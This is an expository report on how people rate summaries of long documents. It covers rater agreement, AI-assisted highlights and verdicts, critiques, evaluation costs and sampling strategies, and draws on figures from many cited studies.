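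This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the book. The raters scored different summaries, and condensing a whole novel is harder than condensing a page of it.

Errors in the lower summaries also made the raters' work harder. Raters agreed with each other less when they found the text they were checking against less coherent. If two lower summaries contradict each other, a rater can't tell which is right without the book. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let raters consult the book in such cases, but this would have complicated their software and made the task harder.

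### Ratings without the source

Raters don't need the source to judge a summary's coherence. In *SNAC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had crowdworkers mark coherence errors in model-written summaries of books and films. The summaries were about 35 to 40 sentences long, and the workers went through them a few sentences at a time. They marked characters who appeared without an introduction, references to events the summary had never mentioned, abrupt changes of scene, and contradictions. One summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, for example, puts a Mr. Darnay on trial for treason without explaining who he is.

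Coherence ratings were unreliable even though raters didn't need the source to give them. When three workers gave each of 100 book summaries a single coherence score from 1 to 5, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.19, compared with 0.48 for news summaries in an earlier study. These scores also reflected grammar and repetition at least as much as gaps in the story. Raters agreed much more on whether a segment of two to four sentences contained an error, with an alpha of 0.69 for crowdworkers and 0.90 for experts.

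Most of what each worker marked was a real error, but each still missed many errors, so Goyal and colleagues combined the marks of all three. Agreement on the exact words at fault was 0.69 for characters who appear without an introduction but only 0.13 for contradictions. To notice a contradiction, a rater may have to remember a sentence from 30 sentences earlier, so a long summary can cause some of the same problems as a long source.

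Raters who notice a contradiction may still need the book to resolve it. Wu and colleagues include a model's summary of the novel *In an Instant* in which a girl called Mo dies in a crash and later attends a wedding. According to a summary by someone who had read the book, Mo survived the crash and her friend Finn died. Someone without the book might think the wedding is the mistake. Raters who knew the book gave the model's summary 3 out of 7 for coherence but only 1.5 for accuracy.

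The coverage scores in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* hardly depended on whether crowdworkers had seen the news article. For the ratings without it, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues asked workers to imagine that each text summarized a longer article and rate how well it did so. The experiment used 100 articles, and each summary received three ratings with the article and three without.

The correlation between the two kinds of rating was 0.93 for whole systems but only 0.53 for single summaries. This might suggest that the article did make a difference to individual ratings, but random disagreement alone could explain the drop. Alpha was 0.35 for the ratings without the article and 0.22 for those with it. By the formula for averaging several raters, the averages of three ratings would have reliabilities of about 0.61 and 0.46. Even if both tasks measured exactly the same thing, the correlation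 we would expect is therefore only about

√(0.61 × 0.46) ≈ 0.53

This calculation is rough because alpha isn't quite the right measure of reliability for this purpose. Some workers also did both tasks, which may have raised the correlation. Still, the result gives little evidence that seeing the article changed the ratings.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues compared the ratings of four workers who had judged summaries both with and without the source article, for about 20 articles. The workers' ratings with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but at only 0.19 with other workers' ratings with the article. A worker's general taste in summaries therefore predicted their score better than the rating of someone else who had the same article.

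In the comparison of newer models, scores changed little when workers had the article. They gave GPT-3's summaries an average of 3.72 without it and 3.76 with it, and the human-written references 2.85 and 2.94. Whether or not workers had the article, their ratings had no real relationship with how many facts from the reference a summary contained.

These articles were short, so the experiment didn't test whether people rely even more on general impressions when the source takes hours to read, though they probably do. It also concerned coverage, and a rater looking for false statements has more reason to consult the source than one asked for an overall impression of the content.

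### Experiments that vary how much raters see

No published experiment appears to have had people rate the same summaries of a long document after reading different amounts of it. The closest experiment, *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024), used 40 dialogues in which one person recommends films to another. Crowdworkers saw none, part or all of the conversation before a recommendation, then judged whether it was relevant to the request and how useful it was. Three workers judged each one. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

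| Earlier conversation shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

When the workers saw none of the earlier conversation, they rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. Siro and colleagues think that people judge favorably when they lack evidence for an objection. This amounts to counting claims they couldn't check as faithful. Schmidtová and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have done the opposite with the hotel descriptions, treating whatever they couldn't find as missing. Raters who have seen too little may be too lenient or too strict, and researchers can't correct for this unless they know which.

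Agreement on relevance rose as the workers saw more of the conversation, although a more even mix of positive and negative ratings may explain some of the increase in kappa. Agreement on usefulness was lowest when they saw the whole conversation. When rating usefulness, the workers also saw the user's next message, which often made the user's opinion clear. The rest of the conversation seems to have made usefulness more ambiguous.

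In these dialogues, workers who saw only the user's first request gave ratings much like those of workers who saw the whole conversation, because users usually stated their wishes early and kept to them. The conversations were also short, at roughly 150 words. In a novel or a long report, the information a rater needs is rarely all in one place.

Kim and colleagues varied how much of a long source was available, but their raters in this experiment were language models. GPT-4 Turbo judged 723 claims about seven books averaging about 98,000 tokens. Human readers had labeled 654 of the claims faithful and 69 unfaithful. The model judged claims with no text, with the quotations human raters had given as evidence, with five passages a search program had picked for each claim, or with the entire book. For each label, the F1 scores below combine the share of claims with that label that the model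 identified and the share of its verdicts with that label that were right. A perfect score is 1.

| Text shown to the model | F1 for faithful claims | F1 for unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Human raters' quotations | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Five retrieved passages | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Entire book | 0.93 | 0.39 |

Without any text, the model called most claims unfaithful. Its F1 of 0.17 for unfaithful claims is what a rater would get by calling all 723 claims unfaithful. The scores imply that it accepted about 18% of the faithful claims with no text, roughly half with the quotations, two thirds with the retrieved passages and about nine tenths with the entire book. We would expect much the same pattern from a rater who calls a claim unfaithful whenever the text they have read doesn't settle it. The additional text mostly helped the model confirm faithful claims.

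Even with the entire book, the model was not good at finding unfaithful claims. Claude 3 Opus did better with the same text, but its F1 on these claims was only 0.58. Both models date from early 2024, and people may respond differently to missing text.

The human raters' quotations were less useful to the model for confirming claims than the retrieved passages were, even though the raters had read the book. Kim and colleagues note that the quotations were often short and referred to characters only as "he" or "she". The raters knew who was meant, but the model had no way to tell.

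## Highlights, search and AI suggestions

Software can do some of a rater's searching. The simplest tools compare one unit of the summary with every sentence in the source, score how similar they are, and highlight the closest matches. For the claim that the bridge repairs will cost £4 million, a tool would ideally highlight the sentence with the estimate, and the rater would then decide whether that sentence supports the claim. Other tools also suggest a verdict, by labeling the claim as supported or by listing errors in the summary. A rater can accept a suggested verdict without reading the evidence, which isn't possible with highlights alone.

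### Highlights on short news articles

In *HighRES*, Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos (2019) tested highlights on 50 short BBC articles. Ten crowdworkers read each article and marked up to 30 words they considered important. The researchers combined the marks into a heat map, with darker colors where more workers had marked the same words. Other workers saw the colored article beside a one-sentence summary and gave the summary two scores from 1 to 100, one for containing all the important information and one for containing only important information.

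Highlights of this kind help with coverage because they show what a summary leaves out. They don't depend on any one summary, so the same set works for every system. But the ten workers agreed little about what was important (Fleiss' kappa was 0.19), and together they marked 38% of the average article.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that the highlights made raters agree more. They measured agreement with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient was lower with highlights in four of six comparisons, higher in one and unchanged in one. But the mean scores rose in all six, and a higher mean lowers the coefficient even if raters disagree as much as before. For one system, the average coverage score rose from 41 to 50 and the coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.80, which implies the standard deviation rose from about 34 to 40. The same rough calculation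 gives a higher standard deviation with highlights in five of the six comparisons.

The highlights widened the gap between the two systems' coverage scores from 1.8 points to 5.5, so they may have helped raters tell good summaries from bad ones. The evidence that they improved agreement is weak, even for articles that take only a few minutes to read.

### LongEval's test on long stories

Krishna and colleagues tested automatic highlights on SQuALITY stories. To choose a matching program, they took 125 units from human-written summaries and marked by hand the source sentences that best supported each one. They tried eight methods of finding those sentences. The best was SuperPAL, a 2021 program designed to link summaries to their sources. The right sentence was among its top three matches for 61% of units, its top five for 68% and its top ten for 77%. The top-three figure was 47% for the next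 best method and 31% for a simple comparison of shared words.

Raters then judged 50 unaltered units and 50 with planted errors like those in the hiring test. The researchers had edited the rest of each altered summary so that it wouldn't reveal the error. Raters worked without highlights, with up to five highlights from SuperPAL, or with highlights made by hand.

| Highlights | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Median time per unit | Median time, first five units |
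|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Made by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

Highlights saved a lot of time on the first five units but none overall. Raters sped up considerably after the first fifth of a summary, with or without highlights, presumably because they had learned where things were in the story. SuperPAL's highlights probably slowed them down on later units, since the overall median time was higher with highlights despite the faster start. Raters who judge only a few units from each source might therefore benefit more from highlights than those who judge every unit.

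The experiment was small, and raters were already 93% accurate without help, which left little room for improvement. Newer programs probably find evidence more reliably than SuperPAL, but better matching alone might not make raters more accurate, because the highlights made by hand didn't.

The planted errors also favored the highlights. If someone changes a name in a true claim, the sentence in the story that supported the original claim now contradicts the altered one, and a highlight can take the rater straight to it. When a model invents an event, the story may contain no sentence that contradicts it.

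### When there is nothing to highlight

A missing highlight is poor evidence that a claim is false, because the program may also fail to highlight the right sentence for a true claim. Suppose that 80 of 100 units are true, and that the program finds the right sentence for 68% of those, as SuperPAL did with five matches. About 26 true units will lack a correct highlight, as will the 20 false ones if nothing in the source supports them. More than half of the units without a correct highlight are then true, so the rater still has to search the source.

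Pronouns and paraphrases make matching harder. In an example from the instructions that Krishna and colleagues gave their raters, the summary says that Retief is not Lemuel's cousin. The evidence is Lemuel's remark "He ain't no cousin of mine", which doesn't name Retief. A program can also find the right passage for a false claim. The claim that Lemuel knocks Retief down closely matches a fight scene, but in that scene Retief knocks Lemuel down. A rater who only glances at the highlight might accept the claim.

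Five raters who had used SuperPAL's highlights on model-written summaries described similar problems. Four found the highlights sometimes useful, and one found them generally useful. The highlights helped most when a summary was accurate or nearly copied the source. One rater said they were "often a mess" when the summary was inaccurate.

All five also used the browser's search function, though one used it only for the biomedical articles. One called it "usually a safer bet" than the highlights and often used it to check numbers. Others searched for names, synonyms, or distinctive words they remembered from reading the story. Search was less helpful for checking emotions and for ideas that the source could express in many ways.

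### Newer tools for finding evidence

Ding and colleagues used a tool that highlighted the parts of the source most strongly linked to whichever summary sentence an annotator selected. The links were based on attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that govern how strongly one part of a text affects how the model processes another. The annotators used the tool throughout, so their labels can't show how much time it saved or whether it caused mistakes.

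Highlighting more of the source can reduce the risk of missing the right sentence. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), annotators saw highlights on the quarter of source sentences most similar to each claim, up to 2,048 tokens. This could work well for a short conversation, but 2,048 tokens would cover less than 2% of a typical novel.

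In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators checked each claim against the 9 or 10 articles associated with it instead of the full collection. Those articles weren't enough for 13% of claims, and annotators sometimes missed evidence in the articles they did have.

Annotators for *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) checked documents that OpenAI's o3 model had proposed as evidence. They had to mark the exact passages that justified each part of a question, so they couldn't approve a document just because it looked relevant. If o3's documents were inadequate, annotators had to search the web for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This left them with the harder searches, and the most common failure was that they couldn't find enough additional evidence either.

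Evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HoT* (2025), people checked a language model's answers to questions after the same model had highlighted the key facts. They took 47 seconds per answer, about 24% less than without highlights. They recognized 84% of the correct answers as correct but caught only 55% of the wrong ones, barely better than guessing. These texts were much shorter than a report or novel, but raters of long summaries could also accept wrong claims if they take a highlight as a sign that the claim is true.

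People may also expect an aid to save more time than it does. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested whether AI summaries helped physicians answer questions about patients' records. The summaries did not save a statistically significant amount of time, although 87.5% of the physicians thought the summaries would speed up their work. Some physicians ignored a summary entirely after noticing what looked like a small mistake.

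A tool can help people notice omissions by showing which parts of the source the summary doesn't discuss. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary of 60 news articles, half about business and half about science. The paper's software places similar articles close together on a map and puts each summary sentence near the articles that support it. A cluster of 26 science articles had no summary sentences nearby, which made the omission easy to see.

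In a test with 18 people, Xu and colleagues compared this map, a second map that arranged articles by the part of the summary they related to, and an ordinary list. Participants answered ten questions about each of three collections. With the second map, they took 8.2 minutes instead of 12.3 and answered 8.6 questions correctly instead of 6.3. More than half of the gain came from two questions about which topics the articles discussed and how often. Everyone also saw highlighted evidence and a language model's verdicts, so the experiment shows the benefit of the layout but not of the AI's evidence.

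### Tools that propose a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) directly compared evidence and verdicts as forms of AI assistance. Crowdworkers used the web to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched for evidence and reached a verdict on each sentence, and different groups of crowdworkers saw different parts of its work. The table covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence.

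| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

Showing raters only the evidence was the one form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict improved accuracy more when the AI was right, but reduced it enough when the AI was wrong to cancel out the gain. Showing two opposing AI arguments neither improved nor reduced accuracy, perhaps because raters ignored them.

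In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped significantly on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made raters less accurate than they were with no help. Experienced raters of long summaries may also gain less from an aid than a test on beginners suggests.

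Earlier research found the same danger. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), some participants checked claims with explanations from ChatGPT. When the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was 35%, compared with 54% for people who saw retrieved passages and 49% for those who saw neither. The participants with explanations spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with correct ones, which suggests they weren't examining the explanations closely.

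Showing people two AI answers instead of one doesn't fully stop them from adopting wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers on items where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy didn't change significantly, but they still adopted a wrong AI answer more than half the time.

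Suggestions may be especially influential when there is no clear right answer, as with coverage and relevance. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task shifted toward those a language model suggested.

Reviewing an AI's answers can be much faster than writing them yourself. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, collecting information from a research article with ChatGPT took less than 14 minutes including human review, 22 minutes less than without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers matched those of people about 90% of the time, but this agreement rate doesn't measure how many of its mistakes the reviewers caught.

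### Critiques of the summary

A critique gives the rater a specific possible fault to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people look for faults in short summaries of passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens. Each summary covered one aspect of its passage, such as a story's setting. Half the time, raters also saw up to eight distinct critiques from a language model, which they could adopt or edit, and they could also write their own.

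Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead raters. Raters found 45% of these flaws with the critiques and 27% without them, in about the same time. With the critiques, they also reported more faults that the summary's writer judged valid, 0.96 per misleading summary instead of 0.62.

The share of valid critiques barely changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. But raters wrote more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Raters wrote roughly one extra invalid critique for every two extra valid ones.

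The largest increase was in critiques about coverage. In one example, a summary of a story's setting describes a medieval kingdom but omits that the story takes place in the video game Minecraft. Once a critique points out the omission, the rater only has to check whether the detail is in the source and whether it matters. Critiques may therefore be more useful for coverage than highlights matched to the summary, which can only mark evidence for what the summary contains.

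Invalid critiques do more damage under the strict rule, because a single one can cause a faithful summary to be rejected. This may help explain why raters who saw GPT-4's suggested errors in the study by Subbiah and colleagues rejected many faithful summaries.

Newer models find many errors, but they still miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI reviewers. The best found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. A model that critiques a summary has an easier task, because it can compare the summary with the source. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the results don't show how many bad suggestions a person would have to sort through to find the good ones.

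### Showing the verdict after the rater has judged

Researchers can keep an annotator's first judgment independent by showing the AI's answer only afterwards. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labeled short texts for clues about the speaker before they saw the model's answer. The model found some clues they had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Ding and colleagues also waited until annotators had chosen their labels before using five language models to look for errors.

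In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how AI suggestions affected experts who checked AI-written research reports in their own fields. The experts first judged claims alone, then reviewed an AI's verdict and reasons wherever it disagreed with them. Of the 143 claims with known answers, the experts initially judged 87 (60.8%) correctly. After the first review, they had corrected 32 of their 56 mistakes and changed only 4 correct answers to wrong ones. They corrected none of the 16 mistakes that the AI had also made.

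Accuracy reached 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger AI systems. The first review added about a third to the time the experts had spent working alone, and all three together added about half. No group rechecked the claims without AI help, so some of the improvement may have come simply from looking at them again.

The experts also checked claims against the wider scientific literature, which is harder than checking a summary against one source. Of the 143 test claims, 120 were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. With only 23 true claims, the experiment can't reliably show whether the AI led experts to reject correct claims.

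## What an evaluation costs and how sampling lowers it

Most of the money in a human evaluation pays for raters' time, which they spend either reading sources or judging summaries. If every rater reads every source and judges all of its summaries, the cost is

cost = D × R × w × (t_read + K × U × t_unit)

where D is the number of source documents, R the number of raters, w their hourly pay, and t_read the hours it takes to read one source. K is the number of summaries per source, U the number of units a rater judges in each summary, and t_unit the time per unit.

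The formula leaves out the cost of hiring and training, which can be significant in a small study. Krishna and colleagues paid all nine applicants to take their screening test, although they hired only six.

### A worked example

Suppose the source is a story of 5,200 words, the average length in SQuALITY. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English fiction at an average of 260 words per minute, so the story takes 20 minutes to read. If each summary has 20 units and each unit takes 41 seconds to judge, the median when Krishna and colleagues' raters worked without highlights, one summary takes nearly 14 minutes. At $15 an hour, the low end of what those raters earned, three raters together cost 75 cents a minute.

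| Summaries per story | Cost per summary, all 20 units | Cost per summary, 10 units | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.25 | $20.13 | 20% |
| 5 | $13.25 | $8.13 | 39% |
| 15 | $11.25 | $6.13 | 46% |

With one summary per story, rating half the units saves only a fifth of the cost, because each rater still has to read the story. Rating five summaries per story saves more per summary, even if raters judge every unit.

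These figures are only illustrative. Wang and colleagues' raters took 20 to 40 minutes to read a story of this length, and if reading takes 40 minutes, evaluating a single summary would cost about $40. The time per unit is also uncertain, because raters were much slower at the start of a summary. If each of the first five units takes 116 seconds, the median for those units, and each of the other 15 takes 41 seconds, judging a summary takes about 20 minutes.

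Some of those 20 minutes may already be reading time. If they include all the reading, the summary costs about $15, and judging only half the units saves 34%. If raters read the story beforehand and still start slowly, the summary costs about $30, and judging half the units saves 17%. Either way, halving the units cuts judging time by less than half, because the slow first units remain.

In this example, fine ratings cost roughly 3.5 times as much as coarse ratings. For coarse ratings, Wang and colleagues paid each rater $16 to read a story and score 15 summaries of it, or $3.20 per summary for three raters. Fine ratings cost $11.25 per summary in the table, also with 15 summaries per story. Matching the precision of fine ratings on these stories would take about 7.4 times as many coarse raters, so fine ratings are cheaper for the same precision. On the biomedical articles, it would take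 at most 2.6 times as many, so coarse ratings would be cheaper if the cost ratio were the same.

### What studies of books have paid

Kim and colleagues paid $200 per book for rating five summaries. The work took about 11 hours per book on average, with a standard deviation of more than six hours, so the pay came to roughly $18 an hour. The total cost for 26 books was $5,200, or $40 for each of the 130 summaries and $1.65 for each of the 3,158 claims.

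Raters took more than five minutes per claim on average, about eight times as long as for a unit in the example above, partly because they also had to explain their verdicts and look for quotations. A study that needs only the verdicts could probably spend much less.

The $5,200 doesn't cover reading time, because the raters had already read the books for pleasure. An average book in the study had about 121,000 tokens, or 91,000 words, which takes nearly six hours to read at 260 words a minute. Paying for that time at the raters' hourly rate would have added about $106 per book, bringing the total to almost $8,000, or $61 per summary. Wu and colleagues' readers took over 12 hours per book, and at that pace the total would have been about $11,000.

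By the first estimate, reading would have cost about half as much as rating. This is less than one might expect for whole novels, because each reader judged five summaries and each judgment was slow. Most of the books also had only one rater. Paying three people to read and rate every book would have cost about $24,000.

Reading makes up a much larger share of the work when judging is quick. Chang and colleagues paid $15 per summary for coherence ratings that took half an hour each. With two summaries for each of 100 books, that came to $3,000 for 100 hours of work. Their raters didn't need to read the books. At 260 words a minute, reading them would have taken about 900 hours, nine times as long as the rating, and cost some $27,000 more at the same pay.

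Chang and colleagues also had raters check errors that another person or GPT-4 had marked. They paid $419 for 1,659 checks, or about 25 cents each, while finding the errors had cost about $2.50 for each one marked. Raters confirmed about 80% of the errors that people had marked. Checking is a cheap way to remove false alarms, but it can't recover errors that the first rater missed.

For the rest of their experiments, they replaced the raters with a language model, and they estimate that this saved $15,000 and 500 hours of human work. The experiments still cost $10,000 in fees for using the models, although this presumably includes writing the summaries.

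### Clinicians' time

Medical studies tend to report clinicians' hours instead of their pay. In Chung and colleagues' study, clinicians spent 1,618 hours on 100 patients, or about 16 hours per patient, for two summaries of a single hospital stay. Much of that time was due to the design, which required about 400 judgments per patient.

Whole-summary ratings take far less time. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), physicians using the PDSQI-9 instrument needed about 10 minutes per summary. The patient notes had a median length of 2,971 words, which would take over 12 minutes to read at the average rate for non-fiction. Even at 300 words a minute, about the fastest that most adults read non-fiction, the notes alone would take 10 minutes. The physicians probably skimmed them, which may have made their scores for thoroughness less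 reliable.

Croxford and colleagues gave the same task to the language model o3-mini, which took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary. Its scores closely followed the physicians' median scores, but when they differed, the model's were usually a point higher. The researchers still needed expensive human work, because they could only tell which model to trust by comparing its scores with those of seven physicians.

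### Rating a random share of the units

Krishna and colleagues tested unit sampling, in which raters judge only a random share of each summary's units. They reused the complete ratings from their comparison of coarse and fine methods, drew random samples of 10% to 90% of the units, and compared the resulting scores with the scores from all units.

With half the units, Kendall's correlation with the full scores was between 0.78 and 0.89. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of summaries that both sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the two sets therefore agreed on the order of between 89% and about 94% of pairs. As in *CQA-Eval*, the correlation is somewhat inflated because the sampled units also count towards the full score.

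Sampling half the units increased the standard deviation between raters by 30% to 40%. This is close to the 41% we would expect, because halving the number of independent judgments multiplies the standard deviation of their average by √2.

The same rule roughly predicts when fine ratings lose their advantage. On PubMed articles, the standard deviation was 7.3 points for fine ratings of all units and 11.8 points for coarse ratings. Sampling 40% of the units should raise the standard deviation of fine ratings to 7.3 / √0.4, or 11.5 points, and sampling 30% should raise it to 13.3. Krishna and colleagues found that coarse ratings varied less than fine ratings when 30% or fewer of the units were sampled. On the SQuALITY stories, where coarse ratings varied much more, fine ratings kept their advantage even with a tenth of the units.

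Each rater got a different sample of the same summary, because in early tests this brought the scores closer to the full ratings. If three raters each judge their own random half, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of them judges any given unit, compared with 1 in 2 if they all judge the same half.

But raters' scores should also vary more when they check different samples. Suppose the source supports 16 of a summary's 20 units and each rater checks half of them. One rater's half may contain three of the four errors and another's only one. Even if raters made no mistakes, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The reported increase of 30% to 40% seems too small to include this effect, which would make sense if the researchers used the same units for every rater when they measured the spread.

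The experiment also can't show how people would work if they had fewer units to judge. They would have less practice with each source and might be slower or less accurate on each unit.

Using fewer raters can be better value than having each rater judge fewer units. In the worked example with one summary per story, three raters who each judge half the units provide 30 judgments and cost $20. Two raters who judge every unit provide 40 judgments and cost $17, because only two people have to read the story. With five summaries per story, the three raters cost less, at $8.13 per summary compared with $8.83 for the two. Two raters also do less to average out differences in strictness, and they can't settle a disagreement by majority vote.

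### When errors are rare

Unit sampling is riskier when a summary has few errors. If one of 20 units is wrong, a rater who judges a random 10 has a 50% chance of never seeing it. If two are wrong, the chance of missing both is

(10/20) × (9/19) ≈ 24%

With three errors it is 11%, and with five it is under 2%.

Judging only some of a summary's units need not bias a system's average score. A summary with one error in 20 units should score 95%. A rater who judges a random half of the units will give it 90% or 100% with equal probability, and over many such summaries these scores average 95%.

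Sampling biases the strict rule, which fails a summary for any error. Suppose half of a system's summaries have one error and the others have none. The true pass rate is 50%, but raters who judge half the units in each summary will pass 75%. Giving three raters different halves helps somewhat, since the chance that none of them gets the unit with the error is only 1 in 8. But the chance that at least two of them get it is only 50%, so a majority vote on that unit would often be impossible.

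Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that sampling may work poorly for summaries with very few errors, but considered this a minor problem because the systems of the time made many errors. In their own data, nearly all the model-written summaries contained an error.

A year later, the best model in the study by Kim and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus, made far fewer errors. Raters called 2.1% of its claims unfaithful, and its summaries had about 23 claims each, which is roughly one unfaithful claim for every two summaries. If these errors were spread at random, a rater who judged half the claims in each summary would miss all the errors in about 44% of the summaries that had any.

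The result depends on what counts as an error. Raters labeled another 6.7% of Claude's claims as only partly supported. If these count too, Claude's summaries averaged two flawed claims, and judging half the claims would miss every flawed claim in only about 26% of the flawed summaries. By this stricter standard, errors were abundant in early 2024, since at most five of the 130 summaries by all models had only faithful claims. Models have improved since then, so summaries with a single error are probably more common, and it is less safe to assume that errors are abundant.

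Researchers who need strict verdicts could sample whole documents instead. Rating every unit for half of the documents costs half as much, because nobody has to read the others. Each rated summary is also as likely to fail as it would be in a full evaluation. But fewer summaries are rated, so the system's average is less precise.

### Dividing a budget

A system's average score is uncertain for several reasons. Some summaries are better than others, some raters are stricter than others, and raters make mistakes on individual units. If these sources of variation are independent and every rater judges every summary, their contributions add up:

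variance of the mean = V_summary / S + V_rater / R + V_unit / (S × R × U)

S is the number of summaries, R the number of raters, and U the number of units per summary. V_summary is the variance in quality between summaries, V_rater the variance in strictness between raters, and V_unit the variance from random mistakes on a single unit. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true average.

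Suppose the standard deviation is 15 points for summaries, 5 for raters and 30 for a single unit. The 30 points correspond to a 10% chance of misjudging a unit. A standard deviation of 5 for raters would put about 12 points between the strictest and most generous of five raters. Bentheim and colleagues found such a gap among their five physicians, so the figure is realistic for at least one study.

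For 20 summaries, three raters and 20 units, the variance is

225/20 + 25/3 + 900/1,200 = 11.25 + 8.33 + 0.75 = 20.33

and the standard error is 4.5 points. The table compares this with other designs, using the costs from the worked example and one summary per story.

| Design | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 stories, 3 raters, all 20 units | $505 | 4.5 points |
| 20 stories, 3 raters, 10 random units each | $403 | 4.7 points |
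| 20 stories, 6 raters, all 20 units | $1,010 | 4.0 points |
| 40 stories, 3 raters, all 20 units | $1,010 | 3.8 points |

The second row assumes that the source supports 16 of the 20 units and accounts for chance in which units each rater gets. Halving the number of units barely affects the standard error, because mistakes on single units were already a small part of the variance. The savings would pay for about five more stories, which would lower the standard error only to about 4.4 points.

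With only three raters, adding stories can't bring the standard error below 2.9 points, because all three may be stricter or more lenient than average.

If the same raters judge two systems, differences in their strictness largely cancel out when comparing the systems' scores. Suppose both systems summarize the same 20 stories, and the difference in quality between the two summaries of a story has a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the difference between the systems is then 3.6 points with shared raters, compared with 5.4 points with a separate panel of three raters for each system.

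A rater's bias doesn't always cancel completely when two systems are compared. A rater who rejects anything the source only implies will be harder on a system that paraphrases than on one that copies. This changes the measured difference between the systems, and adding more stories won't correct it.

When strictness cancels out, spreading raters thinly over many sources is more efficient. Three raters who all read the same 20 stories do 60 readings. If each story had only one rater, the same 60 readings would cover 60 stories, and the standard error of the difference would fall from 3.6 to 2.3 points. But then the study couldn't measure agreement, and nobody would notice if a rater had misunderstood a story. The formula has no term for such misunderstandings, which affect many units of one summary at once, so it makes this design look slightly better than it is.

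The organizers of a 2024 competition for systems that answer questions with cited sources faced a similar choice. Their budget allowed either thorough checks on a few topics or lighter checks on many, according to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025). Each sentence of an answer could cite up to 20 passages, and a thorough check required a judge to read every one to see whether it supported the sentence. The organizers chose more topics, so judges checked only the first passage cited for each sentence. These passages aren't a random sample, so the results may not apply to later citations.

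Other research suggests that studies often have too few raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many items and raters researchers need to show that one system is better than another. When the analysis accounted for each rater's tendency to rate different items in similar ways, significant results required a bigger budget. On a dataset of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20. Faithfulness ratings may need fewer raters, because people disagree less about whether a report contains a date than about toxicity. But three raters may well be too few for coverage ratings, which are more subjective.

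### Choosing which documents to rate

Researchers usually select the documents for an evaluation at random. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) instead tried to find the ones most useful for telling which system is better. A document that every system summarizes equally well doesn't help to rank them, however carefully people rate the summaries.

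They used an automatic metric to score all the summaries first, then tested several rules for choosing which ones people should rate:

- **Variance:** choose documents on which the systems' scores differ most.
- **Consistency:** choose documents on which the metric ranks the systems much as it does over the whole dataset.
- **Difficulty:** choose documents with the lowest average scores.
- **Diversity:** choose documents for which the systems wrote the most dissimilar summaries. This rule doesn't need the metric.
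- **Item response theory:** use a statistical model from educational testing to find documents that are difficult and also separate strong systems from weak ones.

The test used existing human ratings of 17 systems on 100 news articles. For each rule, Zouhar and colleagues calculated how many articles it needed to rank the systems as accurately as a random selection. The consistency rule needed 71% as many articles as random selection, the difficulty rule 74%, the variance rule 83% and the diversity rule 89%. Item response theory saved almost no work here, although it saved some in a separate test on translations.

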